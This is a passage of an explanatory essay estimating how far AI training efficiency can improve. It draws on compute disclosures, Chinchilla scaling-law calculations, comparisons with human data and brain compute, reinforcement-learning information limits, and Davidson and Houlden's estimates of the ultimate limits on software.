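Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall in prices. Gundlach estimates that the cost of a FLOP fell 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, or about 1.6x a year. Dividing the 13x annual fall in price by 1.6 leaves about 8x. Competition can also lower prices. If a company charges $2.50 for work that costs it $1, and a rival forces it down to $1.25, the price halves even though the company's technology and costs haven't changed.

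Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these influences in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining price decline was about 3-fold a year.

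That 3x still doesn't measure training efficiency, because a developer can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training it. If the developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text, each token takes half as much compute to process, but training takes twice as much compute by the 6 × N × D rule.

### Anthropic's training runs in 2026

The best recent evidence about the frontier comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many considerably less. They included some that had advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish credited algorithms with much of the recent improvement. backslashN adds in a forum post (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) that the totals include post-training.

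These are small numbers for 2026. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP in 2025. If compute had grown fivefold a year, the largest runs would have reached about 2.5e27 FLOP in 2026, at least 25 times as much as most of the new Claude models used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in an article published the same day that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth in capability. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP.

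According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have used about 1e27 FLOP.

Anthropic's statement is harder to convert into a yearly rate. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, $30 million buys about 1.4e25 FLOP. Anthropic could therefore have increased its training compute about sevenfold and stayed below 1e26 FLOP. The new models are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but an unknown part of the improvement may have come from larger training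 runs.

McCandlish's word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 1e26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that the first Fable model took about 3e26 FLOP, and that methods introduced in 2026 multiplied effective compute by about three. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that Anthropic has not said which algorithms it used or how much each contributed.

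McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their figures. If he is right, part of the gap between Claude and the industry trend comes from differences between companies and is weaker evidence about progress over time.

Meanwhile, the company's use of compute has grown very quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the rental price used above, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $210 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers and for research, including the experiments that make the final runs efficient.

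### Pretraining loss

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, where lower is better, by publishing Anthropic's. The table, based on 机器之心's reporting, compares OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
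|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A researcher would therefore find a great deal of progress between these models using benchmarks but almost none using loss. This accounts for part of the gap between Byrnes's figure and estimates based on benchmark scores.

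OpenAI's loss fell rapidly in 2026, reaching 0.732 in an unreleased model by November. Anthropic's loss also fell quickly that year. It had been 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 in an unreleased model in November. The two companies use different test data, so their losses aren't comparable. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than before, although the capability index had not sped up as much.

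These figures are evidence against the idea that language-model pretraining had already reached its limit by 2025. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the company's faster progress mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, so better algorithms may account for only part of it. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Zvi doubts this.

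Even with full information about compute, it would be hard to convert a fall in loss into a gain in efficiency. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. Suppose the loss above the floor shrinks with effective compute C in proportion to C^−0.15, which is close to the Chinchilla scaling law for ordinary text. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 then corresponds to an 18-fold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and about a 3,100-fold increase if it is 0.7.

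### What a yearly rate implies about the ceiling

Differences in the yearly rate become very large when they compound. Over five years, 3x a year multiplies efficiency by 3^5, or 243, and 10x a year multiplies it by 100,000. At 3x a year, a model that now takes 1e26 FLOP to train would need about 4e23 after five years, which 100 of the chips assumed earlier could supply in four months. At 10x a year it would need 1e21, which one chip could supply in 29 days. The ends of Ho's 80% range, 2x and 50x a year, give five-year gains of 32-fold and about 300 million-fold.

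These figures only extrapolate a trend. A steady trend shows how much efficiency has risen so far, but it could look the same whether the limit is a factor of ten away or a factor of a million. For any given amount of remaining headroom, the rate determines how soon progress would have to stop.

| Remaining headroom | Time to use it up at 3x a year | Time to use it up at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
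| 10x | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100x | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000,000x | 12.6 years | 6 years |

Anyone who accepts that efficiency grows 10x a year and thinks only a tenfold gain remains must expect progress to end within about a year. Byrnes avoids this conclusion because his ceiling applies only to the core learning algorithm. Better data and post-training could keep raising the wider measure of efficiency after that algorithm stops improving.

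The estimates for recent years are generally higher than the 3x a year for 2012 to 2023, but they include more post-training and more catching up, so they don't establish that progress has accelerated. Rapid progress is also compatible with either a nearby or a distant limit, because every past gain used up some of whatever room for improvement existed. Estimating where the limit lies requires other evidence, such as a learner that already does much better than current models.

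## The case that current models waste a factor of a million

People learn from far less data than current models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel puts the difference at a factor of thousands to millions. In a separate argument, Byrnes compares the operations a brain performs with those in a training run and gets a much smaller factor.

### The gap in data

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to about 210 million words, close to his figure of 200 million tokens for a human upbringing. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of model data to human data therefore depends on the model, and on whether the human total includes what people see, hear and feel as well as language.

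| What counts as human data | Human tokens | Model tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 200 million | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| Language only | 200 million | 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| Language only | 200 million | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| All the senses | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 10,000 |
| All the senses | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 100 |

The factor therefore reaches a million only if the model is trained on about 200 trillion tokens and the human total leaves out sensory data. The machine-learning researcher Albert Gu also says in *More learning, less data* that people need orders of magnitude less data than models, but he doesn't commit to a figure as high as Patel's.

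Patel's other examples come from physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of learning how objects move are included, Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so his estimate implies that the companies used the equivalent of roughly 100 million to 1 billion hours. That would be 5 million to 50 million times the 20 hours of practice alone.

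A commenter on *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* defends the driving example by imagining an algorithm given experience similar to a person's. It would first learn from virtual worlds, videos and books, then spend 30 hours driving real cars. The commenter argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive this way, because if one could, companies would have used this far easier method instead of what they actually did.

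A person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and Patel says this still isn't enough for robots to carry out complex, open-ended tasks. The ratio between the two is about a million. But a 20-year-old operator has also had about 117,000 waking hours to learn how to move and handle things, and including those hours reduces the ratio to the tens. The true ratio must be larger than that because the robots haven't yet reached the operator's skill, though nobody knows by how much.

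Patel thinks even very wasteful training can pay for itself, because a company trains a model once and can use what it has learned in billions of sessions. He expects the inefficiency to matter most in jobs where people regularly face problems unlike anything in the training data.

### Evolution and the senses

One objection is that a fair comparison would include evolution, which gave the brain a form of pretraining over billions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold such pretraining. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, at about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs holds two bits. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough guess for the frontier, needs about 10,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

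Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like the parameters of a trained language model. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the signals that determine what a learner improves. The brain then forms its detailed connections during one lifetime.

The genome is still large enough that a newborn could in principle inherit as much information as it will later take in through language. A token carries at most about 16 bits, so 200 million tokens hold no more than 0.4 gigabytes, about half the genome's capacity. However, much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

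Patel's second reply is that evolution can't explain why models need so much data after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write example solutions and marking schemes for each professional skill. A student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

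Another objection is that the figure of 200 million tokens leaves out most of what a child experiences. Patel accepts that sensory data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which gives the lower ratios in the table. But he doubts that these extra tokens explain human ability, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

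This is good evidence that people don't need any particular sense for general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that they could do without sensory data altogether, because blind people still hear and touch things and deaf people still see. The ratios based on language alone are therefore best read as an upper limit.

### Larger models

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps current models are too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse corresponds to one parameter, the brain is 20 times the size of a model with 5 trillion parameters. Patel responds by citing the tenfold limit mentioned earlier, which he calculates from the Chinchilla scaling law.

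The law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

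To find the largest possible saving in data, we call the parameter term P and the data term Q. For a fixed training compute of 6 × N × D, the loss is lowest when αP = βQ, or P = (β/α)Q, because at that point shifting a little compute between parameters and data does not change the loss.

An infinite number of parameters would remove P. The developer could then let the data term grow from Q to Q + P, which is Q × (1 + β/α), without raising the loss. Since Q is proportional to D^−β, the data can shrink by a factor of

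(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

The published constants contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours in one of the original charts. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published formula less accurate. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also refits the Chinchilla data. Either set of corrected exponents gives a smaller maximum saving.

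| Fit | α | β | Data saved with infinite parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1x |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2x |

A model with 20 times as many parameters, enough to match the number of synapses, would need about 4.5 times less data by the original constants and 4.1 times less by those of Besiroglu and colleagues. If the current model takes 100 trillion tokens, the larger one would still need more than 20 trillion.

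Scaling laws can be unreliable far outside the range of the experiments behind them. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found formulas that fitted the data at least as well as the one the standard method produces. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, these formulas' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

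Patel's conclusion holds despite this uncertainty if the general form of the formula is right. For any value of β, (1 + β/α)^(1/β) is less than e^(1/α), which is about 19 when α is 0.34. A million-fold saving would require α to be below about 0.07, roughly a fifth of the estimated value.

The calculation also assumes that the developer has balanced parameters and data to get the lowest loss for the compute. Companies often use fewer parameters and more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that some models train on 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Adding parameters to such a model could save much more data than adding them to a balanced one, about 160-fold by the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. Some of the data gap for small commercial models therefore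 comes from a choice to save money on inference.

Kim and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain from unlimited compute when data is scarce. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's figure for a human upbringing. Repeating the text more often or adding parameters eventually made the models worse, because they began to memorise it. Penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual prevented this. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions reduced the loss further.

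Kim and colleagues extrapolated from these results to estimate the loss they could reach with unlimited numbers of models of unlimited size. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. Even with unlimited compute, then, 200 million tokens would only match what the standard recipe gets from about a billion, which is still thousands of times less than frontier models use. The gain was larger in a test of further training on mathematical text, where 4 billion tokens gave better results than the usual method got from 73 billion.

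These calculations all hold the loss fixed, but a small drop in loss might sometimes produce a large gain in a practical skill. They still show that adding parameters to the current design is unlikely to close a gap of 50,000-fold or more. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve.

### Learning from rewards

AI companies increasingly train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this is an even less efficient way to learn. He compares the information a model can gain from each token in the two kinds of training.

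Pretraining checks the model's prediction of each token against the actual text. Each token can provide up to 16 bits of information at the start, but Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits by the end, when the model can predict much of the text.

In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before its attempt is scored. If its chance of success is p, the score provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%. Versions of DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens for each problem in a mathematics competition, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person over an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, or less than 0.000001 bits per token.

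These figures are 30,000 and 3 million times lower than 3 bits. Ord gives a more cautious range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He notes that the bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more valuable than others. A model nearly always benefits from learning whether an attempt succeeded, but usually not from learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers could also provide more information by giving partial credit.

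*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning works quickly in practice, sometimes producing large gains after only ten training steps. It argues that pretraining provides many bits about predicting text, most of them irrelevant to the task, whereas a reward provides a few bits about exactly what the developer wants. If the number of bits per token were decisive, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should work better than reinforcement learning, because the model would get a signal from every token. According to the essay, it usually works less well.

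An experiment by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, supports this explanation. They trained a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, raised it only to 83%.

The whole adjustment took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model's training attempts, about 90,000 in all, could have provided at most 90,000 bits of reward. That is too little information to teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. In another set of results, Morris and colleagues report a starting score of 88.2%, so part of the gain may just reflect how they posed the questions or marked the answers.

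Both sides agree that reinforcement learning depends on earlier training. A model that never succeeds gets almost no information from its rewards, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that rewards alone couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits how broadly models learn, so they become very good at the tasks companies choose and improve less at everything else.

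In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord argued that reinforcement learning also scales poorly. By his estimate, 10,000 times more compute for this training brings the same benefit as 100 times more at inference. A commenter called Jacob replied that low information per token can't by itself explain this. If reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining, the first gains take much more compute, but each further tenfold increase should still bring the same improvement.

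Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit the pattern. He suggested that returns fall partly because attempts get longer during training, and noted that R1's attempts grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

Ord's factor of up to a million is separate from Patel's, and multiplying the two would make no sense. Ord's factor also doesn't measure how much compute a better algorithm could save, because most of the bits from pretraining are of little use for the tasks that models learn from rewards.

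### The brain's computing speed

Estimates of the brain's computing speed vary widely. Byrnes begins with a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assumes that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and that each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, for a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues for the lower part of this range. He thinks 1e14 synapses and one FLOP per signal are better estimates, which would mean the brain performs at most about 1e14 FLOP per second.

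He expects a well-written program to need even less. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps, but would need vastly more to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes thinks simulating neurons would be similarly wasteful, and that programmers who understood the brain's learning method could perhaps save another factor of 100, though he admits he has no justification for that number.

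Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022, can perform about 8.3e13 FLOP per second. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a gaming computer with one such card could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The estimate assumes that researchers have had three years to refine the system after learning how to build it. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3e17 FLOP per second five years after its first demonstration, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure.

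Byrnes's case is weaker on memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes, which would fit easily in the card's 24 gigabytes. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. The contents of a brain near that limit wouldn't fit on the card, but Byrnes has kept his original conclusion. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, told him that training would take about 1,000 such cards because of the memory it requires.

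Byrnes doesn't claim that the brain is more efficient than a language model at every task. He compares GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with the tenth or so of the cortex that might do similar work. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds, that part of the cortex uses about 3e12 FLOP for it. Byrnes estimates that one training step of GPT-3 on a single token takes about 3e11 FLOP, a tenth as much. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 1e12, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to threefold. This rough comparison gives no sign that language models use a million times more computation than necessary when they run.

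The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a much more extreme claim. In a discussion Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence "can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982. He also thought human researchers might eventually reach a limit at which human-level AI could run on a home computer from 1995, though getting close to that limit might take a hundred or a thousand years.

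A home computer from 1995 could perform roughly 1e8 operations per second, a millionth of what Byrnes allows for the brain. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. He doubts the one about the 286 because that chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, too little to hold what a person needs to know about the world, and is too slow to work things out again each time instead.

### The gap in compute

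If a brain performs 1e14 FLOP per second, it performs 1e23 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. A training run of 1e26 FLOP uses 1,000 times as much, but that ratio depends heavily on the brain's speed, which is uncertain.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | FLOP in a billion seconds | Compute gap for a 1e26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13, Carlsmith's lowest figure | 1e22 | 10,000x |
| 1e14, Byrnes's upper limit | 1e23 | 1,000x |
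| 1e15, implied by Davidson and colleagues | 1e24 | 100x |
| 1e17, Carlsmith's highest figure | 1e26 | none |

Byrnes infers that ordinary gaming hardware might be able to train a human-level system as well as run it. Raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as the engineer then uses in a year of work. The AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky suggests that the ratio might be several hundred million for AI systems. Byrnes notes that the algorithms differ but has no good explanation for the gap.

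Twenty years of human learning at 1e14 FLOP per second comes to about 6e22 FLOP. One RTX 4090 running at full speed would take about 24 years to do that much computation. A thousand cards could do it in nine days if the work divided perfectly between them. The estimate covers one successful training run and leaves out the research needed to discover the algorithm.

The data gap is much larger than the compute gap for the same model. The earlier 1e26 FLOP run, with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, uses 85,000 times as many tokens as Patel's young adult. It uses only about 1,800 times as much compute as a brain running at 1e14 FLOP per second for 18 years. With Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, the data gap is 500,000-fold. The compute gap is about 50,000-fold if the model uses every parameter for every token, and less if it is a mixture of experts.

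The gaps differ because the brain does much more computation for each token it receives. Over 18 years it performs about 3e14 FLOP per token of language, while training a trillion-parameter model takes 6e12 FLOP per token. Some of the brain's computation goes to sight, movement and other things rather than to learning from language.

An algorithm that matched the brain in both data and compute would therefore save far less compute than data. A millionfold cut to a 1e26 FLOP run would mean training the same model with 1e20 FLOP. Byrnes estimates that a human brain performs that many operations in 12 days.

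## The case that the ultimate limits lie far beyond the human brain

The brain is evidence that learning can take less compute than today's training runs use, but there is no reason to think it is the most efficient learner possible. Evolution was limited to slow cells, and a person has only a few decades to learn. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat the brain's efficiency as short of the limit. Their estimate of a ten trillion-fold gain, or 13 orders of magnitude, combines the gap between a future model and the brain with the gap between the brain and the best possible software.

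### From a future model to the brain

Davidson and colleagues used GPT-6 as their future model. It did not exist when they wrote in February 2025, so they assumed that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gave 1e29 FLOP for GPT-6. That is 100,000 times their figure of 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime.

This ratio measures a difference in efficiency only if the model and the brain do equally useful work with each operation. Davidson and his co-authors use this assumption as a rough guide and accept that it could be wrong in either direction.

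The other 4 to 12 orders of magnitude in their estimate, or 8 of the 13 at the midpoint, would require algorithms more efficient than the brain, and no working example of one exists.

### Seven improvements on the brain

In a longer Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden divide the improvements on the brain into seven parts.

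| Improvement | Reason for expecting it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| More training | The brain has about 1e14 synapses but takes in only about 1e9 pieces of data in 30 years | 10x to 100,000x |
| More relevant data | Experts spend at most 8 hours a day on focused learning in their field | at least 3x to 10x |
| Better data | Most teaching material is much less clear than the best | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from biological constraints | Signals cross the brain slowly, synapses learn only from nearby activity, and different regions can't share one set of connection strengths | 3x to 100x |
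| Combining the best human traits | People vary widely in ability | 3x to 10x |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly and can miss good designs | 3x to 30x |
| Better communication | AI systems could exchange their internal states instead of using language | 3x to 10x |

Some of these ranges are based on calculations. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the compute used in a lifetime of learning would add about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would correspond to roughly ten times the compute. Other ranges, such as the one for a better learning algorithm, are little more than guesses.

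The lower ends multiply to about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and the upper ends to about 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced the upper end to 10 orders.

The largest claimed inefficiency is that the brain gets too little training for its size. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain should receive 2e15 pieces of data, two million times more than it gets. A developer who isn't limited by a human lifespan could train a much smaller network for longer. Davidson and Houlden calculate that this would save 4 to 5 orders of magnitude of compute if the brain followed the Chinchilla scaling law.

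The original Chinchilla constants reproduce their result. According to the formula, a network with 100 trillion parameters trained on 1 billion pieces of data reaches the same loss as one with about 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion. By the 6 × N × D rule, training takes 6e23 FLOP for the large network and about 1.3e19 for the small one, which is 47,000 times less. The small network needs about eight times as much data, the same trade-off that limits Patel's saving from larger models.

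The calculation also shows why the law probably doesn't describe the brain. A language model with 250 million parameters is only about twice the size of the NanoGPT baseline, and no model that small comes close to human ability. Either a second of human experience teaches much more than a token of text, or the brain learns in a way that scales differently. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different law, but still find it very plausible that people die long before their brains have learned all they could. The other six items multiply to between about 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

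### Gains in capability and savings in compute

An efficiency gain of 13 orders of magnitude seems to mean that developers could eventually train today's models with one ten-trillionth of the compute. A training run of 1e26 FLOP would then need 1e13 FLOP, which one of the chips assumed earlier could perform in a fortieth of a second.

Davidson and Houlden explicitly reject this interpretation. Their orders of magnitude describe how far capability could rise with a fixed amount of training compute. If software improved by 10 orders of magnitude, a training run of 1e28 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 1e38 FLOP on the old software. They think the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability may fall by much less, because training a generally capable system must take some minimum amount of computation.

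Davidson and his co-authors' estimate concerns the ultimate capability of AI, while Byrnes's tenfold gain and most of the yearly trends concern the compute needed for a fixed result. Davidson and his co-authors could therefore be right even if the compute needed to train a model like today's can fall only a few thousand-fold.

### From automated AI research to the limit

The longer paper starts from a different future model, one that can fully automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as a system that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the largest run a company could achieve by 2030.

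This estimate puts the model four orders of magnitude behind the brain. Both compute figures are uncertain, so the estimated gap ranges from 2 to 6 orders. Adding 4 to 10 orders for improvements beyond the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

They convert this range into 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, assuming that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, including growth in chips as well as software. The conversion shows how large the improvement would be, but it doesn't predict how long it would take. Whether AI systems doing research could reach these limits depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how many experiments they require.

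### Recalculating with 2026 training runs

The projected 1e29 FLOP now looks far too high for a model of GPT-6's generation. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, such a run would take 10 million chips more than nine months and cost about $210 billion. GPT-5 had already departed from the pattern on which the projection was based.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. The calculation below, which appears in neither paper, uses this actual figure for training compute. It keeps the papers' estimate for the brain and the original 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on it. The middle rows use guesses from Nesov's reply to backslashN.

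| Starting model | Training compute | Gap to the brain | Total | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 as projected in 2025 | 1e29 FLOP | 5 orders | 9 to 17 | 13 |
| Anthropic's next large model, a guess | 1.5e27 FLOP | 3.2 orders | 7.2 to 15.2 | 11.2 |
| First Fable model, a guess | 3e26 FLOP | 2.5 orders | 6.5 to 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 1e26 FLOP | under 2 orders | under 6 to 14 | under 10 |

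The new starting point reduces the midpoint by at least a factor of 1,000. With the longer paper's upper end of 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, the total for a 1e26 run would be 6 to 12 orders, with a midpoint of 9. These numbers are still enormous, but they are even more speculative because at least 80% of the orders of magnitude in the last row of the table come from improving on the brain, compared with about 60% in the original estimate.

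The recalculation doesn't necessarily mean less progress is possible than Davidson and colleagues thought. If the 2026 models are as capable as Davidson and colleagues expected a 1e29 FLOP model to be, developers have already achieved three of the 13 orders of magnitude, and the ultimate limit hasn't changed. If the 2026 models are less capable, they took less compute to train partly because they do less, so they can't simply replace the imagined GPT-6 in the comparison. They know far more facts than any person but still fall short of people in some kinds of work, so nobody can say exactly how much of a human upbringing their training has matched.

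The same substitution is possible in the longer paper. If 1e26 FLOP turned out to be enough to automate AI research, the central gap to the brain would be 2 orders of magnitude instead of 4. With the same margin of error, the gap would range from 0 to 4 orders of magnitude, and the total from 4 to 14.

### Objections to the numbers

Readers of the longer paper mainly objected that nothing in it ruled out much larger gains. One asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3x to 30x rather than 300x or 3,000,000x. That reader also thought the paper's simulations made its inputs look better founded than they were.

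Davidson agreed that this item was especially poorly grounded, since it stood for all the improvements missing from the rest of the list. He said he had interviewed various people about how software might surpass the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He still considered the list informative, because readers can follow the reasoning behind some items and because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements. He also thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

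Davidson and colleagues had a much firmer basis for estimating how far chips could improve, because physics limits the efficiency of conventional chips, while no comparable law is known for how many operations a learner needs. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows at most about 3e20 erasures per joule at ordinary temperatures. They assume that one 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, so conventional chips could reach about 3e19 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's 1e13. Only reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go further.

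Another reader found an addition error in the first version of the longer paper, which gave the combined upper end as 12 orders of magnitude, as the February note had, although the individual items added up to 14. Davidson corrected the sum and kept 10 as the upper end for the model. The reader didn't think 14 was absurd, and pointed out that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas his estimate starts from the brain, which by his figures still performs slightly more operations per joule than the best chips.

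The gains may also overlap, so multiplying them could exaggerate the total. Choosing more relevant lessons and making lessons clearer both reduce the time students waste, so each helps less once the other has been done. A learning algorithm designed without biological constraints might also already include whatever makes some people more able than others. Lowering the upper end from 14 to 10 allows for this overlap, but Davidson and Houlden chose the size of the reduction by judgement.

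In a related objection, one commenter expected people to spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic understanding of the world, and thought evolution had already made the first couple of years of learning very efficient. Better schooling would then save much less than the estimate assumes. If one year out of 30 can't be shortened, removing all the other learning would cut the total by a factor of 30 at most, whereas the estimated gain from more relevant and better data is between 9x and 3,000x. Davidson replied that later learning might still become orders of magnitude more efficient, and that the objection didn't address the brain's shortage of training. He conceded that 13 orders of magnitude seemed like a lot, but stressed that the estimate was about ultimate limits.

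Finally, Davidson and Houlden give a historical reason to doubt that the limit is high. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no example of a much larger gain. A reader objected that this measures savings in compute at a fixed capability, while the estimate concerns gains in capability at a fixed amount of compute, and those could be larger. Davidson accepted that this weakened the historical argument, and he knew of no data on capability gains at fixed compute.

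### What theory says about an optimal learner

Theoretical computer science does contain exact definitions of an optimal learner, but they don't give a usable limit for compute.

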